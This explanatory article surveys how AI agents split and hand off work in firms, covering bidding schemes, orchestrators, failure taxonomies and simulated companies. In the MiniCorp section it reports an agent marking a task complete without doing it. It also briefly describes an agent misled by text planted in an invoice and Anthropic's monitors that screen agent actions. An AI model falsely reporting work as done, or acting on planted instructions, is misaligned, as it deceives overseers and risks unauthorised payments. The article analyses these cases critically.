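# How AI agents coordinate work inside firms: scheduling, task allocation, procurement and compliance

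## What is coordination among AI agents inside a firm?

Coordination among AI agents inside a firm means organizing the tasks that a company has given to several AI systems so that the work is done in a sensible order, without gaps or duplication, and people still make the decisions the company has reserved for them. Most of the tasks are ordinary office work, such as finding an hour when five people can meet, choosing who handles a customer's complaint, ordering laptops, or checking an expense claim against the travel policy. Companies have used software for parts of this work for decades, but software that works out its own steps is newer. A firm that runs several such systems at once encounters problems that managers know from running departments, such as two systems ordering the same part, or each leaving a check to the other so neither does it.

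### Agents, tools and hand-offs

An *agent* is an AI system that chooses its own steps and uses software tools to complete an assigned task. It is usually built around a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A *tool* is any software the model can call, such as a calendar search, a database query or a form that creates a purchase order. The model can only produce text on its own, but tools let it change a record or spend money.

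Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, set out the usual distinction between agents and workflow software in guidance for developers in December 2024. In a workflow, a programmer writes the path in advance and the model fills in particular steps, whereas in an agent the model directs the process and picks the tools as it goes. If an invoice arrives without an order number, workflow software follows whatever branch its programmer wrote for that case, probably one that leads to a queue of exceptions. With no sequence specified in advance, an agent might search past orders from the same supplier, find two candidates, compare the delivery dates and ask the warehouse in writing which delivery arrived.

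An agent can adjust to what it finds along the way, and Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* treats this ability as the main difference between agents and older workflows. But the firm cannot read the agent's steps off a diagram beforehand. In a fixed workflow, the programmer does most of the coordination in advance by deciding which steps must wait for others. With agents, some of that coordination happens during the work.

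*Workflow vs. Agent*, a post on the developer site Hugging Face, points out that many systems mix the two designs in practice. A purchasing system might follow a fixed order from request to quote to approval, and leave only the search for suppliers to the model. A buyer therefore learns little from the label "agent" on a product, and it is more useful to ask which decisions the model makes.

An *orchestrator* is an agent that splits a task, gives the parts to other agents and combines the results. For a laptop purchase, it might have one agent compare quotes, another check the budget and a third draft the order. Some groups of agents have no orchestrator. PYMNTS's *Multi-Agent Systems Move Business AI From Chatbot to Operations* describes two kinds of design that Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has outlined for financial firms. In one, a supervisory agent assigns tasks and reviews the outputs.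 In the other, more distributed kind, the agents collaborate within set constraints.

A *hand-off* is the moment when one agent or person passes work to another, and information is easily lost there. Suppose the agent that compared the laptop quotes noticed that the cheapest one excludes delivery, but left this out of its message to the agent that drafts the order. The drafting agent has only that message and the records it can open, so unless it rereads the quote, it will draft the order with the wrong price. *Delegation* is broader than a hand-off, because whoever delegates a task also passes on some authority to carry it out.

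### Ability, access and authority

People often confuse what an agent is able to do, what the company's systems let it do, and what the firm has authorized it to do. Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to check incoming invoices. On Tuesday the agent finds that a supplier has billed the same delivery twice, under two invoice numbers, and that the second payment will go out on Friday.

| Action | Is the agent able to do it? | Do the systems let it? | Has the firm authorized it? |
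| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recognize the duplicate | Yes | Yes, it can read the ledger | Yes |
| Message the accounts manager | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop Friday's payment | Yes | Yes, the payment system accepts the command | No, the manager decides |
| Change the supplier's bank details | Yes | No | No |

The agent has the ability and the access right to stop the payment but lacks the authority. It should escalate the decision to the manager and wait for the answer.

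"The agent may not stop payments" can mean two things. In the case in the table, the payment system would accept the agent's command, and only a written instruction or a company policy forbids it. At another firm, the payment system would reject the command because the agent's account can only read the ledger. Nobody would notice the difference on an ordinary day, but it matters when the model misreads its instructions or mistakes text planted in an invoice for an order from its employer. The agent could then stop a payment unless its account was read-only.

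An agent can also have the authority to act but lack the system access to do so. The manager may have authorized the agent to hold any duplicate below €500, while the IT department has given it a read-only connection. The agent then puts no money at risk, but the manager receives a message about every trivial duplicate and has to place each hold by hand.

Different people control an agent's ability, access and authority, and the three change at different speeds. Ability can jump when a developer releases a new model. Administrators set access, largely through the credentials they issue to the agent. Authority comes from managers, finance rules and the law, and it usually ends at some approval limit, such as a sum of money. A better model therefore gives an agent no new authority, but it can expose access that was already too broad. An agent that could not work out the payment command last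 month may manage it this month with the same account and permissions.

### Why firms have anything to coordinate

Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston gave the standard definition of coordination, "managing dependencies between activities", in *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994). If no task depends on another, there is nothing to coordinate. They drew on fields including economics, organization theory and computer science, and sorted dependencies by type, along with the methods people use to manage each.

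Some tasks need the same limited resource. If three workers want one machine, they can queue for it, use preset time slots, let a manager settle each clash, or bid. Malone and Crowston treated task assignment as the same kind of problem, with workers' time as the limited resource. The Contract Net protocol, an early scheme for sharing out tasks among programs, also uses bidding. Other tasks have to follow one another, as when a purchase order must wait for a budget check, and firms manage these through notification, sequencing and tracking. The output of one step must also be usable in the next, so firms standardize it or ask the people who will use it what they need. Meetings have to be scheduled because they require several people at the same time. The orchestrator has to break large goals into smaller tasks.

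A system can manage one of these dependencies well and miss another. For example, an orchestrator may divide three purchases correctly among three agents, but the agents can still overspend if they all check the same budget before any of them spends from it.

Malone and Crowston hesitated to call this a theory. They described the field as a collection of analogies, scattered results and partial frameworks, and it is more useful as a checklist than as a source of predictions. One of their assumptions also holds less well for language-model agents. They thought incentives mattered far more among people than among computer programs, since a programmer usually controls a program module's incentives completely. The developer of a language-model agent has less control, because the model has to interpret the developer's instructions and can misinterpret them in ways that can't be found by reading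 the code.

Dependencies are harder to handle in a firm because no person or program knows everything relevant. The warehouse staff know which delivery arrived, the legal department knows which contract applies, and a buyer knows why the firm always pays one supplier early. *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production* (Garicano, 2000) models how a firm should organize work when it is hard to match a problem with the person who can solve it. In the model, the best structure is a pyramid, in which production workers learn to solve the most common or easiest problems and pass the exceptional or harder ones up to specialists.

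Suppose, for illustration, that each agent handles 100 invoices a day, settles 95 and passes the other five to a human specialist who can answer 40 questions a day. That specialist can support eight agents. If the agents learn to settle 98, each passes on only two, and the specialist can support 20.

Garicano showed that his model matches known patterns in how organizations are structured. *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg's survey of later work, reports that the empirical studies so far support the approach, though it calls that literature nascent. These studies cover human organizations, and the model fits AI agents imperfectly. It explains the pyramid by the cost of acquiring knowledge, since it would not pay to train every clerk in rare tax cases. This reason for specializing is weaker among agents, because a firm can run a thousand copies of one AI model, all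 with the same general training. The copies still differ in what they know about the firm, because they can open different records. An agent may also send a case up the pyramid when it knows the answer but lacks the authority to act, as in the duplicate-invoice case, where the manager supplies authority and perhaps no knowledge.

Whatever the reason for passing a case upward, someone must have time to handle it. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives an example with two agents in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is writing a checkout page and needs to know whether a customer may combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Both agents have stopped to wait for the same person, so answering one delays the other. Human attention is a shared resource in Malone and Crowston's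 sense, and it can create a dependency between otherwise unrelated tasks.

By June 2026, human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produced more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Figures that Anthropic released in September, reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, show that its agents made more than a billion decisions in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it ran and blocked about one in 47,000. Another system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a human. This is a very steep version of Garicano's pyramid. It depends on the software picking the right 50, and the counts alone don't show whether it does.

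### How common this is

The most widely quoted adoption figure comes from *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Among respondents from organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 percent said their organization was scaling agents (the phase after experiments and pilots) in at least one business function, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organizations the share stayed flat at 22 percent. McKinsey defined an agent in much the same way as above, as an AI system, based on a foundation model (a large general-purpose model), that acts in the real world and can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow by itself.

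These are percentages of respondents to an online survey in May and June 2026, 595 of them at large organizations and 1,035 at smaller ones. They reported on their own employers, and most were senior. Of the 1,490 who described their own use of AI at work, 1,078 were executives or senior managers. The 40 percent figure covers only large organizations, but others can easily leave that out when they repeat it, as Wang and colleagues do.

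Agents are much rarer in any single kind of work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12 percent of all respondents were scaling agents in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management, 10 percent in software engineering and 3 percent in manufacturing, the lowest of the functions. The shares for human resources, supply-chain management, and risk, legal and compliance were between 3 and 10 percent. The 40 percent is therefore not the share of large firms in which agents buy supplies or check that staff follow the rules.

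In the same survey, 37 percent of respondents attributed at least some of their organization's earnings before interest and taxes to AI, about the same as in 2025. The earnings question covered every use of AI, including chatbots, at organizations of every size, so comparing this result with the rise from 27 to 40 percent can't show that agents are unprofitable. Tinkoff and colleagues add that even respondents who saw no effect on company-wide earnings reported financial effects within particular functions.

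Mint reports that in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* puts the number at over 30,000. The count is Anthropic's own, and it doesn't measure how many tasks the agents finished or how often they passed work to one another. Anthropic is also a very unusual firm, since it builds the model and employs a great many programmers. An Anthropic study from early 2026, covered in The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, found that agent use was concentrated in software development and that other industries were only starting to try it.

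McKinsey asked people how far their organizations were using agents, and Anthropic counted the agents on its own platform. Neither measured coordination, since a firm can have thousands of agents that never exchange a message. Numbers on agents that work together are scarce and poor. PYMNTS repeats a claim by Databricks, which sells software for building such systems, that multi-agent workflows grew by more than 300 percent over several months. The article gives no starting number, and even a customer that went from one workflow to four would show growth of 300 percent.

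## How do agents decide who does which task?

In a firm with several agents, a programmer can decide in advance which agent gets each task, for example by sending every invoice to the same one. The agents can also bid for a task, or an orchestrator can split it and hand out the parts. Any of these methods depends on knowing who can do the work and how soon they could start. Orchestrators are common in language-model systems, but bidding is easier to start with because the agents' messages show this information.

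### Bidding for tasks

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, designed a bidding scheme for a network of computers with no shared memory and no central controller. The computer that has a task to give out is its *manager*, and the one that carries it out is the *contractor*. These roles last for one task only, so a machine can manage one task while it works as a contractor on another. The process has five steps:

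1. The manager announces the task. Its message contains a short description, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information each bid should include, and a deadline.
2. Computers that meet the conditions rank the task against others they have heard about. An idle computer can then bid on the task it ranks highest.
3. The manager ranks the bids as they arrive and awards the contract. It can do so before the deadline if a bid is good enough.
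4. The contractor does the work. It may split the task and announce the parts itself, in which case it becomes the manager of those subcontracts.
5. The contractor reports the result to its manager, sometimes after interim reports.

Smith demonstrated the scheme in a simulated network of sensors that tracked vehicles. Each manager needed several types of sensor spread across its area, while each sensor worked best with the nearest manager, so the sensors chose which manager to bid to and the managers chose among the bidders. *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving* (Davis and Smith, 1981) describes this kind of exchange as negotiation.

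Suppose a purchasing agent needs someone to search 400 old supplier contracts for automatic-renewal clauses, a job that takes about three hours. Three agents bid, and each states its price and how much work it already has.

| Agent | Price | Work already in its queue | Price plus €1 per hour of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | €6 | 6 hours | €12 |
| B | €8 | 1 hour | €9 |
| C | €11 | None | €11 |

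If the purchasing agent looks only at price, A wins and starts six hours later. If an hour's delay costs the firm €1, B wins. The purchasing agent can score each bid as *c* + *wq*, where *c* is the price, *q* the hours in the queue and *w* the cost of an hour's delay, and choose the lowest score. A wins if *w* is below €0.40, B wins between €0.40 and €3, and C wins above that. With *w* at €1, winning the first job leaves B with four hours of work ahead of it, so it would score €12 on a second identical job and C would win that one.

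Smith handled workload more bluntly, by letting only idle computers bid, so C would have been the only bidder and won at €11. This rule saves messages and stops one machine from bidding for far more work than it can do. But a manager may receive no bids and not know why, so Smith let managers ask for an immediate reply such as "busy" or "ineligible". If every machine is busy, the manager can wait and announce the task again, but if every machine is ineligible, it should loosen the conditions. On a crowded network the process can run in reverse, with idle machines announcing to managers that they are available.

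Bidding works only if the bids are accurate. In an earlier system that Smith discusses, a bid was the amount of spare memory, which a computer can measure. A language-model agent would have to estimate how long 400 contracts will take, and an agent that habitually underestimates would win work that should have gone to another agent. Software can also auction people's time. Electric Elves, an early system of office assistants, used an auction to choose who would present at a meeting.

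### Orchestrators and fixed routing

An orchestrator splits a request into parts and writes a description of each part for the agent that will carry it out. When the results come back, it can send out more work before combining them. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lists other things the orchestrator decides, such as whether it can override a worker and when the group should stop.

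In the Contract Net, a manager that has already identified the right contractor can skip the auction and send the award directly, but the contractor can refuse and give its reasons. An orchestrator's workers need a similar way to refuse. Otherwise a worker that lacks a file or a permission may attempt the task anyway, and the orchestrator may mistake the result for a proper answer.

Information can also be lost when one agent describes a task to another in writing. If a worker agent is told to find the cheapest supplier, but not that the goods must arrive by Friday, it can follow its instructions perfectly and still choose a supplier that delivers too late.

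Fixed routing uses a rule, rather than an agent's choice, to send each kind of work to an agent in a *standing role*, a lasting job held by one agent. The MiniCorp project works this way. The table compares the three methods for a single task that any of three agents could do.

| | Bidding | Orchestrator | Fixed routing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Messages | Six: an announcement, three bids, an award and a report | Two: a description and a result | Two: a hand-off and a result |
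| Information needed | Each bidder knows its own cost and workload, and the manager compares bids | The orchestrator knows what each worker can do and what the task depends on | The author of the rules foresees the kinds of work that will arrive |
| Where it fails | Bids are wrong, or nobody bids | The orchestrator stops, or splits the task badly | The agent in the role stops, or no rule fits the case |

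The total of six messages includes the announcement only once, although every agent has to read it. An orchestrator also sends more than two messages if it goes back to a worker for another round.

Smith's design handles machine failures better than the orchestrator pattern does. If a contractor fails, its manager can notice and announce the task again, and no single machine's failure can stop all the auctions. In the orchestrator pattern, everything passes through one agent, and a fault there can be hard to recognize. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes such a fault in 25 runs of Magentic-One, Microsoft's orchestrator-based system. The model provider's content filter rejected a call that the orchestrator used to track progress, and the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The existing labels identify the orchestrator as the agent at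 fault in four of those runs and another agent in the other 21.

Bidding is less useful when a firm can start another copy of the same agent whenever the queue gets long. Agent C in the example would then always be available, probably at A's price. An auction makes more sense for resources that the firm can't copy, such as a specialist's time or the only agent with access to the payroll system.

### When dividing the work helps

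Kim and colleagues ran the most systematic comparison of one agent with several. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, for 260 combinations of model, task set and structure. Each model worked in five structures:

- one agent alone;
- independent agents, whose outputs the system joined together without comparing them;
- an orchestrator with workers that communicated only with it;
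- peers that debated until they reached a consensus;
- a hybrid, with an orchestrator and some messages between workers.

Every structure used the same prompts and tools and had the same total budget of *tokens*, the fragments of text that models read and write. With a larger budget, a team could do better simply by using more computing. The table gives average success rates, rounded to whole percentages.

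| Task set | Kind of work | One agent | Orchestrator | Best team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finance Agent | Entry-level financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 63% (orchestrator) |
| WorkBench | Common business tasks | 63% | 62% | 66% (peers) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | 32% | 32% | 35% (peers) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software problems | 52% | 51% | 51% (hybrid) |
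| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34% | 28% | 35% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in Minecraft | 57% | 28% | 35% (hybrid) |

Kim and colleagues report that multiple agents outperformed a single agent by 80.8 percent in finance. One agent could read company filings while another looked at regulation and news and a third assessed the effect on operations, all at the same time. A single agent had to go through the same sources one after another and did not get far into them.

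On PlanCraft, every multi-agent structure did worse than a single agent, and independent agents did worst, at 17 percent. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the diorite to the crafting grid and made the wall. With multiple agents, an orchestrator assigned one worker to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. The first two jobs were pointless, since the recipe was available instantly and every agent could see the inventory.

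WorkBench is probably the closest match to a firm's ordinary office work, and dividing the work among agents made little difference there. Dividing it among peers raised performance by about three and a half percentage points, while using an orchestrator lowered it slightly.

The fixed budget makes this a fair test of structure, but it may also make teams look worse than they would in practice. Runs averaged only 4,800 tokens, and Kim and colleagues attribute the PlanCraft losses partly to messages using up tokens needed for reasoning. A firm could pay for more tokens, but it would have to compare the extra cost with the gain. That cost can be considerable, since a single agent took about seven turns on average, an orchestrated team 28 and a hybrid 44.

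Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb, that more agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 percent of tasks. They call this their most robust result. The evidence for it is weaker than that. In their statistical model, the relevant terms for the number of agents *n* and the single agent's score *P* are

(0.040 − 0.236*P*) × log(1 + *n*),

with the variables in standardized units. The expression turns negative when *P* passes 0.17, which they convert to a success rate of about 45 percent. But the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 0.236 loses its significance once they allow for the fact that results from the same task set resemble one another. What survives that check is the effect of *P* alone, which shows only that tasks on which one agent does well are also easier for teams. WorkBench, where peers improved on a single agent that was already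 at 63 percent, doesn't fit the rule either. On the other hand, the rule matched 94 percent of 16 combinations of model and task set in software and command-line work. It seems reasonable as a warning that good single agents leave less to gain, and much too precise as a cut-off.

The statistical model picked the best structure in 87 percent of held-out cases, but those cases came from the same six task sets. It was less accurate at predicting success rates on a kind of task that was not in its data. A firm would still need to test a single agent and a team on a sample of its own work, particularly since the newest models in the main comparison, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025.

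Kim and colleagues conclude that, under a fixed budget, teams of more than three or four agents leave each agent too little for reasoning. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in application development, token use per agent is lowest at around eight agents. These results are compatible because total token use kept rising even as use per agent fell. Eight is therefore not necessarily the size at which a firm gets the most work for its money.

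### How errors spread

One agent's mistake can spread to the whole team, more easily under some structures than others. Kim and colleagues estimated how much extra work coordination failures created, relative to a single agent. The factor was 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for the hybrid and 4.4 for the orchestrator. Independent agents did worst because nothing compared their answers before combining them, whereas an orchestrator at least reads what its workers send.

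Independent agents failed on 63 percent of tasks on average and single agents on 53 percent, a ratio of about 1.2, so the 17.2 figure does not mean seventeen times as many wrong answers. Kim and colleagues report that this ratio is generally between 1.1 and 1.3. The larger factors come from an analysis of the tokens in each run, and they did not significantly predict success once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination.

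Single agents left out something already established, such as an earlier figure, in 16 to 25 percent of cases. The orchestrator reduced this to 8 percent. Coordination failures, such as two agents misreading each other's messages, were rare with an orchestrator, at 1.8 percent, but reached 12.4 percent in the hybrid. The hybrid added side conversations to a hierarchy, which gave the agents more ways to miscommunicate.

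*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents debated by criticizing one another's answers and abandoned a correct minority view. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and the later ones gave a confident probability without checking whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence. The paper suggests that designers may be able to predict how a team will fail from its structure. A handful of cases can't establish that, but human committees and assembly lines are known to fail in similar ways.

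### What goes wrong in teams

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, compiled the standard list of failures in multi-agent systems. Human experts read records of agents at work and sorted the problems into 14 types. They agreed closely, scoring 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A language model then helped label a larger collection, which reached 1,642 records from seven systems in the October 2025 revision. Failure rates ranged from 41 to 86.7 percent.

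| Category | Share of failures | Types |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not knowing when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task description (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), leaving the assigned role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.8%) |
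| Checking | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

Some later papers quote an earlier set of counts. For example, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives 41.77, 36.94 and 21.30 percent for the three categories, from a little over 200 records.

Many of these failures can happen with a single agent, which might repeat itself or decide on one action and then take another. Ignoring another agent's input and withholding information clearly require a second agent, but together they make up only 2.7 percent of the failures. The counts are a good guide to what happens inside such systems, but they don't measure how much of the trouble came from dividing the work.

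Studies from 2026 found different proportions of failures. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied the same 14 types to agents that could consult a stronger model, and the most common failures were ignored input, which had been close to the bottom of the original list, and wrong checks. The rise in ignored input is less surprising because agents that receive more advice have more of it to ignore. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) argues that any one system tends to fail in a limited number of recurring ways. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that patterns differed between models, and that language models used as judges disagreed about the finer causes of the same failure. A firm can therefore learn very little from the original percentages about what its own agents will get wrong.

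Poor checking has been a more consistent problem. In *Ask Your Advisor*, checking failures remained common on software problems under every arrangement the researchers compared. The right repair depends on the cause, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces "incorrect verification" to five kinds of origin. For example, the checker may have accepted an invented fact, repeated another agent's bad decision because it had the same inputs, or approved a good solution to the wrong task after a garbled hand-off. Access to the source would help with the invented fact, but to catch a solution to the wrong task, the checker needs to see the original request.

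The list also has gaps. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) collected failures from research papers and from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. It mapped these failures to the 14 types and found that 63 percent of those from GitHub and 67 percent of those from the literature matched none of them. These figures are rough, because the researchers agreed with the mapping in only 36 of the 50 cases they examined individually. They also found that the older list makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents.

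Cemri and colleagues studied agents that shared an orchestrator and a workspace, whereas *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looks at agents that act for different people and keep private information. Its list includes two allocation failures with no equivalent in Cemri's taxonomy: nobody discovers that an agent has a capability, or the choice of agent depends on how someone worded a description. In Smith's terms, both are failures to connect a task with the right contractor.

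### Should the team copy the organization chart?

A firm might divide tasks among its agents by the roles its staff already have, such as buyer, budget controller and lawyer. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) argues for learning from firms, which gain economies of scale as they grow but later face rising coordination costs. Cemri and colleagues provide more specific evidence from ChatDev, a system in which agents play the staff of a software company. Its success rate rose by 9.4 percent when the researchers made sure that the agent playing the chief executive had the final say.

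The ChatDev result supports clear decision rights, but it doesn't show that the agents needed to be a chief executive and staff, since the designers could have given the final say to an agent with no title. Cemri and colleagues also argue that better models alone won't remove all these failures, because capable members can still fail in a badly designed organization. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) starts from the same argument but proposes redundant agents that reach a consensus, a structure most firms don't use.

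Garicano argues that firms have specialists because knowledge is costly to acquire, but this reason is also weaker among copies of one model. In PlanCraft, splitting recipes and inventory into separate jobs added work but no knowledge. The hybrid, which looks most like a real office because it has managers and conversations between colleagues, used the most turns and had the most coordination failures. However, Kim and colleagues varied who could message whom and did not test job titles or departments. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give the same work to a team modelled on the organisation chart and a team designed around the task.

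Dependencies between tasks are a better starting point than the organization chart. Two agents can compare quotes and check the budget at the same time if neither task affects the other, even if one department handles both. When each step needs the result of the last, one agent should probably do them all, even if they span three departments. *A Practical Guide to Agentic AI Transition in Organizations* (Bandara, Gore and colleagues, 2026) similarly advises firms to start from existing manual processes and hand them to specialized agents, while people coordinate the agents. Its advice draws on practical experience, and it evaluates only one case, a small tourism business.

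### The case for a single agent

A single agent keeps the whole history of a task in one place, except for what no longer fits in its working memory. A team of agents has to compress that history into messages, which can leave out important details. A single agent also doesn't have to wait for an orchestrator. Gao and colleagues, cited by Kim and colleagues, found that the benefits of teams shrink as models improve. Cemri and colleagues describe teams' gains on popular benchmarks as often minimal.

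It therefore makes sense to try one agent first and see how it fails. If it runs out of time with half its sources unread, more agents could help. If it misunderstands the request, an orchestrator built on the same model may misunderstand it too and pass the mistake on to every worker. Where a team does make sense, it may be better to use the stronger model for the workers than for the orchestrator. On the web-browsing tasks, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one in all three model families.

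Besides improving performance, dividing work can limit the damage from mistakes and satisfy approval rules. A single agent that handles a whole purchase needs access to the supplier list, the budget and the payment system, so one misreading can do damage in all three. Many firms also forbid the person who prepares a payment from approving it. Applied to agents, the same rule would require a second agent or a human to approve a payment even if one agent could process it well alone.

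## What happens when agents hold permanent jobs in a company?

An agent with a permanent job builds up a backlog, and other agents send it work because of its role, unlike a worker that an orchestrator creates for a single task. Its permissions also stay the same, so a firm can permanently assign ordering and approval to different agents. Researchers have tried arrangements like this in two simulated companies and one small, real shop.

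### How the simulated retailer works

In *MiniCorp*, Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2026) built a simulated online retailer run entirely by AI agents. All the agents use OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One is the chief executive, and others manage areas such as supply, demand, quality and finance. Each agent keeps its role for the whole run, which lasts eight weeks in some experiments and 26 in another.

A role definition lists the business data the agent is responsible for and the types of decision it may propose. It sets no deadlines, no standard of evidence and no rule for when to escalate. The agents work these out by email and chat, and each manages its own queue of messages. Every simulated week follows the same steps:

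1. The simulator gives the agents raw tables of business data, without any analysis.
2. The agents query the tables, write to one another and propose actions.
3. The chief executive accepts or rejects each proposal.
4. Once every agent is idle and no message is on its way, the simulator carries out the approved actions and works out the next week's market.

The agents choose from a fixed list of actions, such as setting a price or advertising budget, or placing a purchase order, because the simulator can't carry out a decision written in ordinary prose. The simulator calculates sales and profit from how customers search, click and buy, and how rival sellers respond.

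All the agents in MiniCorp can read the same business data. A real firm would probably not let its buying agent see payroll data, so MiniCorp is a better test of how agents share authority than of how they share information.

### Work that carries over

Zeng and colleagues recorded where 30,248 pieces of work came from. Fifty-eight percent carried over unfinished from the previous week. Another 31 percent came from colleagues, with 21 percent arriving in ordinary messages and 10 percent in urgent ones that interrupted what the agent was doing. The agents planned only the remaining 11 percent themselves at the start of the week.

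Zeng and colleagues regard this mix as realistic, since employees also inherit much of their work or get it from colleagues. But a high carry-over percentage can also mean that a company is falling behind, because an unanswered complaint returns to the queue every week and is counted the same way as a month-long supplier audit.

In *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?*, Zhu, Yue and colleagues (2026) measured lateness more directly. They simulated a year at a software company with 15 agents: a boss, several managers and 11 kinds of worker. Their system, TaskWeave, breaks the yearly goal into quarterly, monthly and weekly plans. A separate model turned each plan into a checklist, and the researchers counted how many items the agents completed on time and how many they completed at all.

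With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the agents finished 82 percent of monthly items on time and 93 percent eventually. With GPT-4o-mini, the figures were 77 and 91 percent. With GLM-4-Flash, they finished 58 percent of weekly items on time and 68 percent eventually. LLaMA 3.1 70B's plans were too unstructured to score. These models are much older than GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failures of the weakest ones are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

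The scoring was also generous. Under their instructions, the judging models could count a task as complete if the agents had started on its goal or if partial work clearly contributed to it. The models relied heavily on the company's own records, and when the researchers withheld status summaries and lists of key work, the completion rate fell by about 50 percentage points. People checked a tenth of the judgments.

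Agents did not always get the share of work expected for their job titles. TaskWeave sends each subtask to the agent whose role description fits it best, choosing only from those the delegating agent may use. An expert had estimated what share of the work each role should receive, such as 15 percent for the data analyst and 5 percent for the quality tester. Stronger models came fairly close to these shares, while weaker ones overloaded some roles and left others with little to do.

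### Finding a problem without the authority to fix it

MiniCorp's quality agent can find a batch of defective products, but only the supply agent can propose putting it on hold. The quality agent has to ask the supply agent, which then reports back on what it did with the batch. Zeng and colleagues counted 704 exchanges from quality to supply and 595 in the other direction. The totals don't pair requests with replies, so they don't show how many requests went unanswered.

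The chief executive was at one end of the other four of the six busiest channels. The quality agent's requests bypassed the chief executive, but the hold still needed the chief executive's approval and took effect only the following week. A defect could therefore involve three agents before anything happened to the stock. This process was slower, but it meant that a false alarm from the quality agent could not take a product off sale by itself.

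Most work needed less conversation than this. In every category, the agent that owned a piece of work sent no messages about it at least 80 percent of the time.

Sometimes a message helped only by drawing an agent's attention to a problem it already had the data and authority to fix. In one test, six product listings had been switched off as sold out, although the warehouse had stock. The supply agent noticed in the first week, but only the demand agent could switch the listings back on. The demand agent could read the same data but was planning other work, and it restored the listings after the supply agent messaged it about them.

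### How the agents responded to trouble

Zeng and colleagues put the company into ten difficult situations and ran each one twice, for eight simulated weeks each time. A run succeeded if the agents proposed the right action and the chief executive accepted it. That happened in 11 of the 20 runs, and in another four the agents did part of what was necessary.

| Situation | Successful runs | What the company did |
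| --- | --- | --- |
| Backlog of real and false damage claims | 2 of 2 | Refunded the real claims and paid nothing on the others |
| Listings off despite available stock | 2 of 2 | Switched all six back on in the first week |
| Seasonal fall in demand | 2 of 2 | Left prices and advertising alone, as it should have |
| Shortage of a part that many products share | 1 of 2 | Aimed purchase orders at the affected products |
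| Advertising for sold-out products | 1 of 2 | Paused all 15 listings in one run and none in the other |
| Product with a cheap component | 1 of 2 | Approved a better component once |
| Rivals driving up the cost of advertising | 1 of 2 | Defended the budget once and cut it once |
| Collapse in a product's ratings | 1 of 2 | Kept the advertising budget and worked on quality |
| Supplier shipping many defects | 0 of 2 | Audited the supplier and held stock, but kept buying from it |
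| Four urgent problems, with capacity for one | 0 of 2 | Worked on the loudest alarm instead of the problem that was growing |

The two successes in the seasonal dip are weak evidence of good judgment. The right response was to do nothing, and the agents did nothing because they were deadlocked. Excluding the seasonal dip, the company succeeded in 9 of 18 runs.

The agents exchanged 15,970 messages, but sending many messages did not mean they were solving the problem. They discussed the falling ratings widely but never assigned the work to anyone. When rivals drove up advertising costs, no message mentioned competitors. In the test with four urgent problems, the agents passed a wrong priority from one to another, much as errors spread in the teams that Kim and colleagues studied.

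In one case, the supply agent found 19 listings for out-of-stock products and asked the demand agent to pause them. The demand agent replied with detailed data, never addressed the request, and marked the task complete without pausing any listings. Zeng and colleagues call this evasive, but an agent that had misread the request could have left the same records. Either way, the company could have caught the problem by closing the request only after confirming that the listings were paused. TaskWeave's judges relied partly on agents' summaries, and a judge that read only the summary might well have counted this task as done.

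Two runs per situation are too few to say which problems such a company handles well. If the agents had an even chance in every situation, they would still succeed both times in about a quarter of them and fail both times in another quarter. Zeng and colleagues also tested only one retailer and one model. They checked the simulated market against published studies and found that its response to price changes was close to the real-world benchmark. They had not yet repeated those checks in independently generated versions of the market.

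### Does it help to have an agent in charge?

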